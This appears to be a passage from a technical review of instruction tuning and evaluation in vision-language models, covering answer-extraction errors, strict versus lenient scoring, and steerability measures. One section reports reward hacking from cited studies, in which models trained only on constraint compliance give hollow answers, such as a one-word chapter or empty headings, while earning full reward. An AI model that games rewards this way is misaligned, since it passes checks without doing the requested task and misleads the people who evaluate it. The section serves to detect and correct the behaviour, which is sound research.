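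Training cut InternVL3.5's gap to Qwen3-VL on MM-IFEval-Pro from 14.1 points to 1.8, but left its gap on MM-IFEval at about 11.6. If the training had mostly taught a general ability to follow constraints, we would expect the MM-IFEval gap to narrow too. The gap on IFEval did narrow, from 11.3 points to 7.8, probably because IFEval's constraints are more like those in the training data. Much of the gain on MM-IFEval-Pro therefore seems to come from practice with the kinds of constraint it tests.

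The study also includes items that test whether a model follows the user's request over text printed in the image. These items don't explain the overall improvement, since Qwen3-VL's score excluding them rose by a similar amount, from 81.21 to 91.16.

### Were format failures hiding the models' ability?

Xiao and colleagues say that answers marked wrong on general benchmarks are often correct but in a form the scoring program can't read. They cite their results on nine benchmarks as evidence that training on constraints lets these tests measure a model's ability more accurately.

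| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university subjects) | 62.55 → 64.00 | 61.00 → 62.00 |
| MMMU-Pro | 40.98 → 41.32 | 42.08 → 41.73 |
| MathVista | 76.60 → 77.00 | 73.30 → 72.30 |
| MathVision | 40.72 → 42.13 | 36.77 → 35.36 |
| MathVerse | 34.01 → 33.37 | 28.68 → 28.42 |
| MMBench, English | 86.76 → 86.68 | 82.38 → 82.56 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 84.79 → 85.13 | 81.44 → 81.70 |
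| OCRBench (text in images) | 90.00 → 90.10 | 84.10 → 83.90 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 85.07 → 84.68 | 83.12 → 82.99 |
| Average | 66.83 → 67.16 | 63.65 → 63.44 |

The results show that the training did little harm, but they are poor evidence for the claim about hidden ability. Qwen3-VL's average rose by a third of a point, with six scores up and three down. Xiao and colleagues write that InternVL3.5 also gained on science and document tasks, but its scores fell on four of the five science and maths tests and on both document tests. On MathVision, one model gained 1.41 points and the other lost the same amount. Changes this small could easily be noise, since each result comes from a single training run.

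If format failures had been lowering benchmark scores, InternVL3.5 should have gained more accuracy than Qwen3-VL, because its compliance on MM-IFEval-Pro rose by more than twice as much. But it may have had few such failures on those benchmarks to begin with, since a model can break word limits and still give a multiple-choice answer that a program can read.

Format failures can hide a lot of ability when the scoring is poor. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU and first scored it at 8.9%, far below chance on multiple-choice questions. When they improved the program that extracts the answers and ran it on the same saved responses, the score rose to 55.1%. But Xiao and colleagues measured 62.55% for this model before training, so their scoring must already have been extracting most of its answers.

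Other studies have found that the size of the problem depends on the model and the scorer. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports that programs could extract an answer from an average of 99.3% of responses by proprietary vision-language models and 95.1% by open ones. If 60% of the open models' unreadable responses were correct, perfect extraction would raise their average accuracy by only about three points. Llama-4-Maverick was an exception, with readable answers in just 77.1% of its responses. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a text-only contest on linguistics puzzles, better extraction raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1 but didn't change the scores of runs with clean formatting.

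Xiao and colleagues could test their claim by rescoring the old responses leniently. Qwen3-VL's MMMU score rose from 62.55 to 64.00 under their usual scoring. If format explains that rise, lenient scoring should raise the old responses' score to about 64 and leave the new responses' score roughly unchanged. If the old responses still score 62.55, the gain must have another cause, such as better reasoning or chance. This test would require only the saved responses and a better extraction program.

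The extraction program mustn't solve the question itself. *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark of measurements in medical images, guards against this by having a language model quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program then checks that the quote appears in the response and extracts the number from it. Answers that the original program could parse stay unchanged.

In text-only work, this test shows that an apparent gain in accuracy came from formatting. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several combinations of rewards for training a model on maths word problems. With strict scoring, a combination of three rewards reached 58.5% and a combination of five reached 65.1%. When the scorer accepted a number anywhere in the response, the combination of three reached 67.7% and the combination of five reached 67.2%.

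Lenient scoring can also show a real improvement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a text-only model's lenient accuracy in maths rose from 30.0% to 40.8% during a long training run. Its strict accuracy also ended at 40.8%, and 98.3% of its responses had the required tags. Most of the changes in the model's internal features came within the first 50 steps and concerned formatting, while the smaller improvement in reasoning built up later.

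### What models learn when only constraints count

Rewarding a model only for compliance can make it worse at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. The clearest recent evidence comes from text-only models.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the constraint data that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 if it didn't, whatever its content. By step 180, the reward had levelled off at 1, and the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words.

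The model was asked to write a chapter of an alternate history of the 1911–12 revolution in China, with no word repeated more than four times. It replied "China" and received the full reward. When asked to solve a counting problem and include quotations nested three levels deep, it wrote a long series of numbers in quotation marks and again received the full reward. Other responses contained section headings with no text under them or a single phrase repeated many times.

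Partial credit, as in MM-IFEval-Pro, doesn't prevent models from learning to follow constraints more often while answering requests less well. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained text models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using the same reward, the share of constraints met. On average, the share of test prompts on which the models complied rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while a judge model's rating of how well they answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

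Even leading models can meet a constraint without giving a useful answer. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation with exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but got a quality rating of 2. Its answer to the same request without the constraint got 9.33.

### How researchers detected it

Compliance scores can't reveal this behaviour, because hollow responses get full marks. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish accuracy from compliance in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. Their text-only benchmark, MOSAIC, attaches up to 20 constraints to a writing task, such as a marketing email, and scores each one separately, which is good for finding specific weaknesses. For example, Qwen3 8B produced valid JSON 99.6% of the time but organised text into lists with dashes only 33.6% of the time. Some constraints concern meaning, but every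 model met the requirement for a clear purpose at least 99% of the time, so that check hardly distinguishes between models. Purpura and colleagues didn't train any models, so MOSAIC doesn't show which rewards cause or prevent hacking.

Goldstein and colleagues detected the problem by tracking length alongside reward. They found that responses with fewer than 30 words that scored at least 0.8 rose from 28.5% of the model's responses at step 180 to 38% at step 390. A short response can be good, so this share is only a warning sign, but reading the responses confirmed that many were worthless.

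Yoon and colleagues compared the quality of responses to the same prompts before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where the model met the constraints only after training. It also fell by 1.26 points where the model met them both before and after, so the decline wasn't limited to difficult constraints.

A third approach is to test whether models take obvious shortcuts. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this with text models. For example, a model asked to write a blog title in double angle brackets can pass the format check by putting the word "title" in the brackets instead of inventing one. The researchers kept these test instructions out of training so that the model couldn't learn to avoid detection. However, the measure covers only the shortcuts they thought of.

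### Rewards that also protect the answer

Goldstein and colleagues' remedy was to make content part of the reward. In their dataset, LIFT-Train, the model drafts a document from an outline. Each section has its own constraints, such as using a keyword three times, writing in German or explaining how a tournament began. Programs check the first two, and a judge model checks the third. The reward is

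$$R = 0.1\,S + 0.9\,B$$

where $S$ is the share of checks passed on the document's structure and $B$ is the share of all other constraints met.

With this reward, responses stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of the high-scoring ones had fewer than 30. This comparison is weak evidence because a task that asks for a whole document makes short answers unlikely. A better control used LIFT-Train prompts without outlines, which are more like IFTrain's, and responses didn't collapse there either. The topics still differed, and only IFTrain used an all-or-nothing reward, so the content checks may not explain the whole difference.

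The researchers say that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful content would score close to zero. Their formula doesn't seem to guarantee this, because $B$ includes keyword counts and other constraints that programs check. If half of the constraints in $B$ are of this kind, which is plausible given how they generated the tasks, a response that met only those and the structural checks would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The reward probably works because meaningful content can add the other 0.45.

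The table compares the two kinds of training after 180 steps. Goldstein and colleagues built LIFT-Bench with the same process as LIFT-Train, while AdvancedIF and ComplexBench come from other researchers and include checks on content.

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
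| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train avoided the losses on the two outside tests, but it raised those scores by less than a point and hardly helped on IFBench. Its 39.9-point gain on LIFT-Bench may come partly from exploiting a lenient judge, since the same judge supplied both the reward and the test score. When people reviewed 305 of the judge's decisions, they found that 78 responses had failed their constraint, and the judge had passed 45 of those.

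Guo and colleagues used a stricter combined reward, which is 1 only if the response meets every constraint and a judge model decides that it fulfils the purpose of the request. Adding the judge's condition cut the rate at which the model triggered their traps from 14.53% to 7.60%.

Yoon and colleagues avoided using a judge during training. They took the original model, from before reinforcement learning, and measured the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, that it assigned to a response given the request without its constraints. Hollow responses tend to score low on this measure. The researchers set a lower limit, $\ell_0$, from the original model's answer to the full request, and an upper limit, $\ell_1$, from its answer without the constraints. With $r$ as the share of constraints met, the new reward is normally

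$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The upper limit is needed because repetitive text is also highly probable. When the bonus simply increased with probability, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With both limits, average quality across the models was 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51. Compliance rose from 26.98% to 34.64%, less than half the increase from the constraint-only reward. Some of that larger increase evidently came from responses that no longer answered the request properly.

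Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left almost no gain in compliance (22.22% to 23.00%). Xiao and colleagues used no such penalty for MM-IFEval-Pro. Their models' scores held steady on general benchmarks and rose slightly on MIA-Bench, which also grades content. This is some evidence that the models didn't start giving answers that follow instructions but say little. But the paper doesn't report response lengths or quality ratings on its own test, which most resembles the tasks where training rewarded compliance.

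## How to separate a gain in control from a gain in accuracy

Each experiment described so far lacks something needed to tell better control from better vision. The Vision-Flan study, for example, never asked its models for both short and long answers, and the VC-IFEval paper reported only the average of its two scores. A test that could settle the question for a given model would include one starting model, a control trained on the same data without instructions, the same images under several instructions, and separate scores for compliance and correctness.

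### The four parts of the test

Every version should start from the same model, because the starting point strongly affects the result. Researchers would take one model with a trained connector, test it as it is, and train all the other versions from copies of it.

The control model trains on the same images and target responses as the instruction-tuned model, but without the instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a text-only version, in which each training item contains only the response and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The loss is computed on the response as usual, and the model receives the user's instruction at test time. A vision-language version would keep the image in the input, so the control model would learn to write "red" for a photograph of a red bus without being given a question. Any improvement in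 the control model over the starting model then comes from the images and responses, and any further improvement in the fully tuned model comes from the instructions.

Removing the question is a drastic control because "red" is then an arbitrary thing to write about a bus. A milder control would keep the question and drop only the format instruction, or use a task name, as in MultiInstruct. Shiono and colleagues came close to this second design, but their target answers also differed.

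Responses can also reveal the request. If a caption begins "Here is a short description", a control trained only on responses still learns something about requests for short descriptions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports a check for this with text-only models, where slightly under 10% of the training responses began by rephrasing the request. Removing most of the rephrasing hardly changed how often the response-only version of OLMo beat the instruction-tuned one (43.7% before, 43.3% after).

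Each image needs several instructions because a model may do the right thing without using the request. For example, if a table holds only a cup and a tray, a robot that puts the cup on the tray may just be doing the obvious thing. *RoboFollow* (2026), a benchmark for robots, therefore uses scenes where several actions are possible and only the instruction determines which is right. Transcription is the obvious task for a photograph of a page of text, so a tester could ask for a summary as well. The test without the image detects the opposite failure, in which a model follows the request and ignores the picture.

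Finally, researchers should score each response twice, once for compliance and once, leniently, for correctness. Each response then falls into one of the four outcomes from the red bus example.

### A worked example with 1,000 responses

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about images before and after instruction tuning, and is told to answer each one in a single word. The numbers in this example are invented.

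| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and compliant | 400 | 680 |
| Correct only | 350 | 90 |
| Compliant only | 100 | 170 |
| Neither | 150 | 60 |
| **Strict score** | 40% | 68% |
| **Lenient correctness** | 75% | 77% |
| **Compliance** | 50% | 85% |
| **Correct among compliant responses** | 80% | 80% |

A paper that reported only the strict score would show a gain of 28 points, although the model gives the right answer just 2 points more often. The strict score is the compliance rate multiplied by the share of compliant responses that are correct:

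$$0.50 \times 0.80 = 0.40 \qquad\qquad 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

The 80% doesn't change, so by this breakdown the whole gain in the strict score comes from compliance.

Even the 2-point rise in correctness may be chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because different models tend to get the same questions right. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 if neither happened. The standard error of the difference is then

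$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(d_i)/n}$$

If 100 answers improved and 80 got worse, the standard error is about 1.3 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6, so we couldn't rule out no change. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would raise the standard error to 1.9 points.

When a test uses several instructions per image, the results for each image aren't independent, because a model that misreads an image will probably get all the questions about it wrong. The same paper recommends grouping such questions when calculating the standard error. In the extreme case where 1,000 questions cover 250 images and the four results for each image always change together, there are only 250 independent results, and the standard error doubles to 2.7 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the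 question-by-question method to more than two models, which the test needs because it compares the starting model, the control and the tuned model.

### The set of compliant responses has changed

The 80% figures from before and after tuning are not directly comparable, because 500 responses complied before tuning and 850 did afterward, so each percentage covers a different set of questions.

Suppose that the 500 questions with compliant answers before tuning still have them afterward, and that accuracy on them rises from 80% to 90%, or 450 correct answers. To reach the total of 680, 230 of the 350 newly compliant answers (66%) must be correct. Every number in the table stays the same, but the harder questions that joined the compliant group hide a real improvement on the original 500. Accuracy on the other half of the test would have fallen from 70% to 64%.

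Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn social scientists that if a treatment changes who belongs to a group, comparing only members of that group can distort the estimate of the treatment's effect. Here the treatment is tuning, and the group is the compliant responses.

Both the original and the tuned version of a model can answer every question, so researchers can compare their correctness on the questions where both gave compliant answers, and separately on those where only the tuned version did. The overall lenient score covers all 1,000 questions, which avoids comparing different sets of questions, but it depends on extracting the answers correctly.

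Another reasonable breakdown gives a slightly different result. If no answer had changed between right and wrong, and the same 90 correct answers had remained non-compliant, then 660 of the original 750 correct answers would be compliant after tuning, giving a strict score of 66%. On this calculation, compliance accounts for 26 of the 28 points and correctness for the other two.

### Asking for one word, then for two sentences

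A model can score high on compliance with a single instruction by answering the same way whether or not the instruction is present. A control model trained on thousands of one-word answers may answer every question in one word, so it will appear to comply perfectly if every test question asks for one word.

A paired-instruction test can distinguish a model that follows length instructions from one that happens to give answers of the requested length. The tester asks the same question about the same image in two separate conversations, requesting one word in the first and two sentences in the second. The model gets credit only if it obeys both instructions. A model that always gives one-word answers satisfies 50% of the individual instructions but 0% of the pairs. A model that picks one of the two lengths at random satisfies 50% of the individual instructions and 25% of the pairs. A model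 that obeys each instruction 85% of the time, independently, would satisfy about 72% of the pairs.

The content must also stay the same, so researchers should report how many pairs comply and how many of those are correct both times.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a similar test on text. They gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes each question under two instructions, such as choosing the correct option and choosing an incorrect one. Among the questions a model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction, their failure rate is the share on which it still gave the correct answer when told not to. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model answered 70% correctly but had a failure rate of 95.7%. The largest answered 95% correctly and had a failure rate of 4.2%. They read each choice from the probabilities of the four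 option letters, so badly formatted answers can't explain the difference.

A model can avoid failure on this measure without doing what the new instruction asked. In another of their tasks, the model had to give twice the answer to a maths problem. If the answer is 12, the model should write 24, but writing 17 doesn't count as a failure. A model that responded to the reversed instruction by choosing among four options at random would have a failure rate of 25%, and the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on the reading questions was 25.1%. That model may have been following the instruction most of the time, but the failure rate alone can't show that. A paired test should therefore give credit only for the response the user requested.

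It should also use several wordings of each instruction. When the same 9-billion-parameter model had to report the opposite sentiment of film reviews, its average failure rate was 50%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three versions of the instruction.

### How MMBench extracts answers

Separate scores for control and accuracy depend on how reliably the evaluation finds the answer in a badly formatted response. MMBench first uses a simple rule to look for an option letter. If the rule finds none, GPT-4 receives the question, the options and the response, and returns the letter of the closest option, or "Z" if none is close.

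Liu and colleagues report how often the rule could parse a response and how many points GPT-4 added, so we can estimate accuracy separately for the responses the rule could parse and those it couldn't.

| Model | Responses the rule could read | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 62% | 66% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 93.6% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 83% | 66% |
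| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 89% | 44% |

VisualGLM's badly formatted answers were about as likely to be right as its well-formatted ones, so compliance and correctness were nearly independent. They were related for Qwen-VL-Plus and GPT-4V. For GPT-4V, this is partly because it refused some questions, mostly about celebrities, and a refusal counts as both badly formatted and wrong.

OpenFlamingo v2 had the reverse problem. The rule could parse more than 99% of the model's responses, but the answers were close to guesswork. Accuracy was 36.7% when the model answered each question once and 2.6% when it had to be right with the options in every order.

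### What extraction errors do to the result

To check GPT-4, volunteers extracted the choices by hand from about 420 responses that the rule couldn't parse. GPT-4's extractions matched theirs on 91.5% of them. An error rate of 8.5% on such responses would affect about 3% of all VisualGLM's answers but fewer than 0.1% of LLaVA's, because the rule could parse nearly all of LLaVA's answers.

Errors like these can make a gain in compliance look like a gain in vision. In the worked example, suppose the extractor misses 8.5% of the correct answers in non-compliant responses. It loses about 30 of the 350 such answers before tuning, but only about 8 of the 90 afterward. Lenient correctness then appears to rise from 72.0% to 76.2%, a visual gain of 4.2 points instead of 2.

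Extraction can also give a model too much credit. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in vision-language models, warns that this happens when a scorer searches the response for the reference answer and the model only mentioned that answer while reasoning. If the untuned model writes longer responses, this would inflate its score and hide a real improvement from tuning.

Simple rules fail at very different rates, even within one family of models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers text models, a rule failed on 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to a set of science questions, but on none of the 9-billion-parameter version's answers. Such differences can change which model ranks higher. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B ranked above Qwen-3-32B on a test of general knowledge when a rule scored the answers, but below it when people read them. In *Scoring-Rule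 Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which uses a test on Indian financial regulation, Gemma 3 4B's errors fell from 86 to 24 when a judge model rescored its answers.

Researchers also disagree about how to score unreadable responses. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, because failing to give a readable answer is partly a failure to follow instructions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) excludes them. If none of the non-compliant responses in the worked example were readable, counting them as wrong would give 40% before tuning and 68% after, while excluding them would give 80% both times. Excluding them therefore means comparing scores on two different sets of questions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* does record whether a rule or a judge model produced each verdict, so readers can recover the strict score. Other benchmarks would do well to copy this.

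A better extractor can't fix errors that the requested format forces a model to make. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 generated portraits that experts had rated for 40 emotions. One of the benchmark's prompts demands exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that identifies only three has to add 22 others. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance with that prompt (−0.001 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but scored 0.432 with a prompt that didn't fix the number.

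Hallmen and colleagues then asked 11 open models a yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability of "yes" as the rating. On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, average agreement with an expert rose from 0.425 to 0.553, compared with 0.468 between two experts. No model had further training, so the whole gain came from how the researchers asked for and read the answers. But the gain was small and inconsistent on real photographs. Probabilities are a useful check on whether tuning changed what a model can recognise, though a user sees only the written answer.

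### Formal measures of steerability

A paired test gives a yes-or-no result, but many requests are a matter of degree. The measures of miscalibration and side effects from Chang and colleagues can handle these. In vector form, with $a$ as the change the user requested and $b$ as the change the model made, they are

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|a \cdot (a-b)|}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert b_\perp \rVert}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

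where $b_\perp$ is the part of $b$ at right angles to the request.

Both miscalibration and side effects need to be measured, because a model can avoid side effects by ignoring the user. Before reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B returned the text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests in one experiment. Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects reduced their average from 0.147 to 0.025 but increased miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463.

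For image captions, one coordinate could be the share of statements that are true. Suppose a user asks for a longer caption, which means raising length from 0.2 to 0.6 and keeping truth at 0.9. The new caption scores 0.5 for length and 0.7 for truth. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the side-effect score is 0.2/√(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.55. The model added most of the requested length, but some of what it added was false.

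Chang and colleagues say their framework extends easily to multimodal models, but it would need two additions. Their task starts from an existing text, whereas a photograph has no length or formality, so researchers would have to start from the model's default caption. They would also need a reliable way to measure whether the caption is true. Chang and colleagues chose properties that a program can calculate so that measurement errors wouldn't look like steering errors. Checking a caption's facts takes annotated images or a judge model, and the judge's mistakes could look like side effects.

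*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between what a model can produce and what users can get it to produce. A model has a producibility gap if it can't read the number on a bus, and a steerability gap if it can read the number but buries it in a paragraph however the user asks. By this definition, a model with only one possible output is perfectly steerable, because users always get the best it can do. The same model would score zero on the paired-instruction test, so "steerable" in this sense differs from what that test measures.

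To measure steerability on its own, Vafa and colleagues showed people an image a text-to-image model had generated and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it. Other people rated 60% of the attempts as unsatisfactory. Researchers could adapt this test to vision-language models by showing users a caption the model had written and asking them to get the model to write it again. Correctness would need a separate score, since the caption might be false.

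### Controllability as a set of reachable outputs

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of controllability from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft. An output is reachable from a starting point if some allowed input produces it. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting point or, in a looser version, from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting points. A "readout" function, such as a word count, turns each response into the value being controlled.

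We can't try every input, so they work out how many random samples are enough. For one starting point with $N$ possible output values, the number is

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing a value and $p$ is the smallest probability that counts as reachable. A second formula gives the number of starting points.

For a vision-language model, the starting point would be an image with a question, and the input would be the format instruction. Suppose we divide answer lengths into 10 bands and set both $p$ and $\alpha$ to 0.1, with an error tolerance of 0.1. For 95% confidence overall, the formulas require about 57 images with 95 instructions each, or 5,415 responses. That is manageable for word counts, but the number of possible values grows quickly if we control length, tone and level of detail together.

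A model whose answers varied in length at random would reach all 10 bands and count as fully controllable, even though it ignored the requested length. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure calibration, or how closely the output matches the request. When they asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for text at a given level of formality from 0 to 1, it missed by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random levels. With five examples in the prompt and five rounds of conversation, a 4-billion-parameter version reached every level and had a median error of 0.09.

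The experiments cover language models and text-to-image models, but none that answer questions about images. The guarantees apply only to the chosen inputs, readout and starting points. A result for holiday photographs would not apply to X-rays, and a result for word counts would not show that the answers were true.
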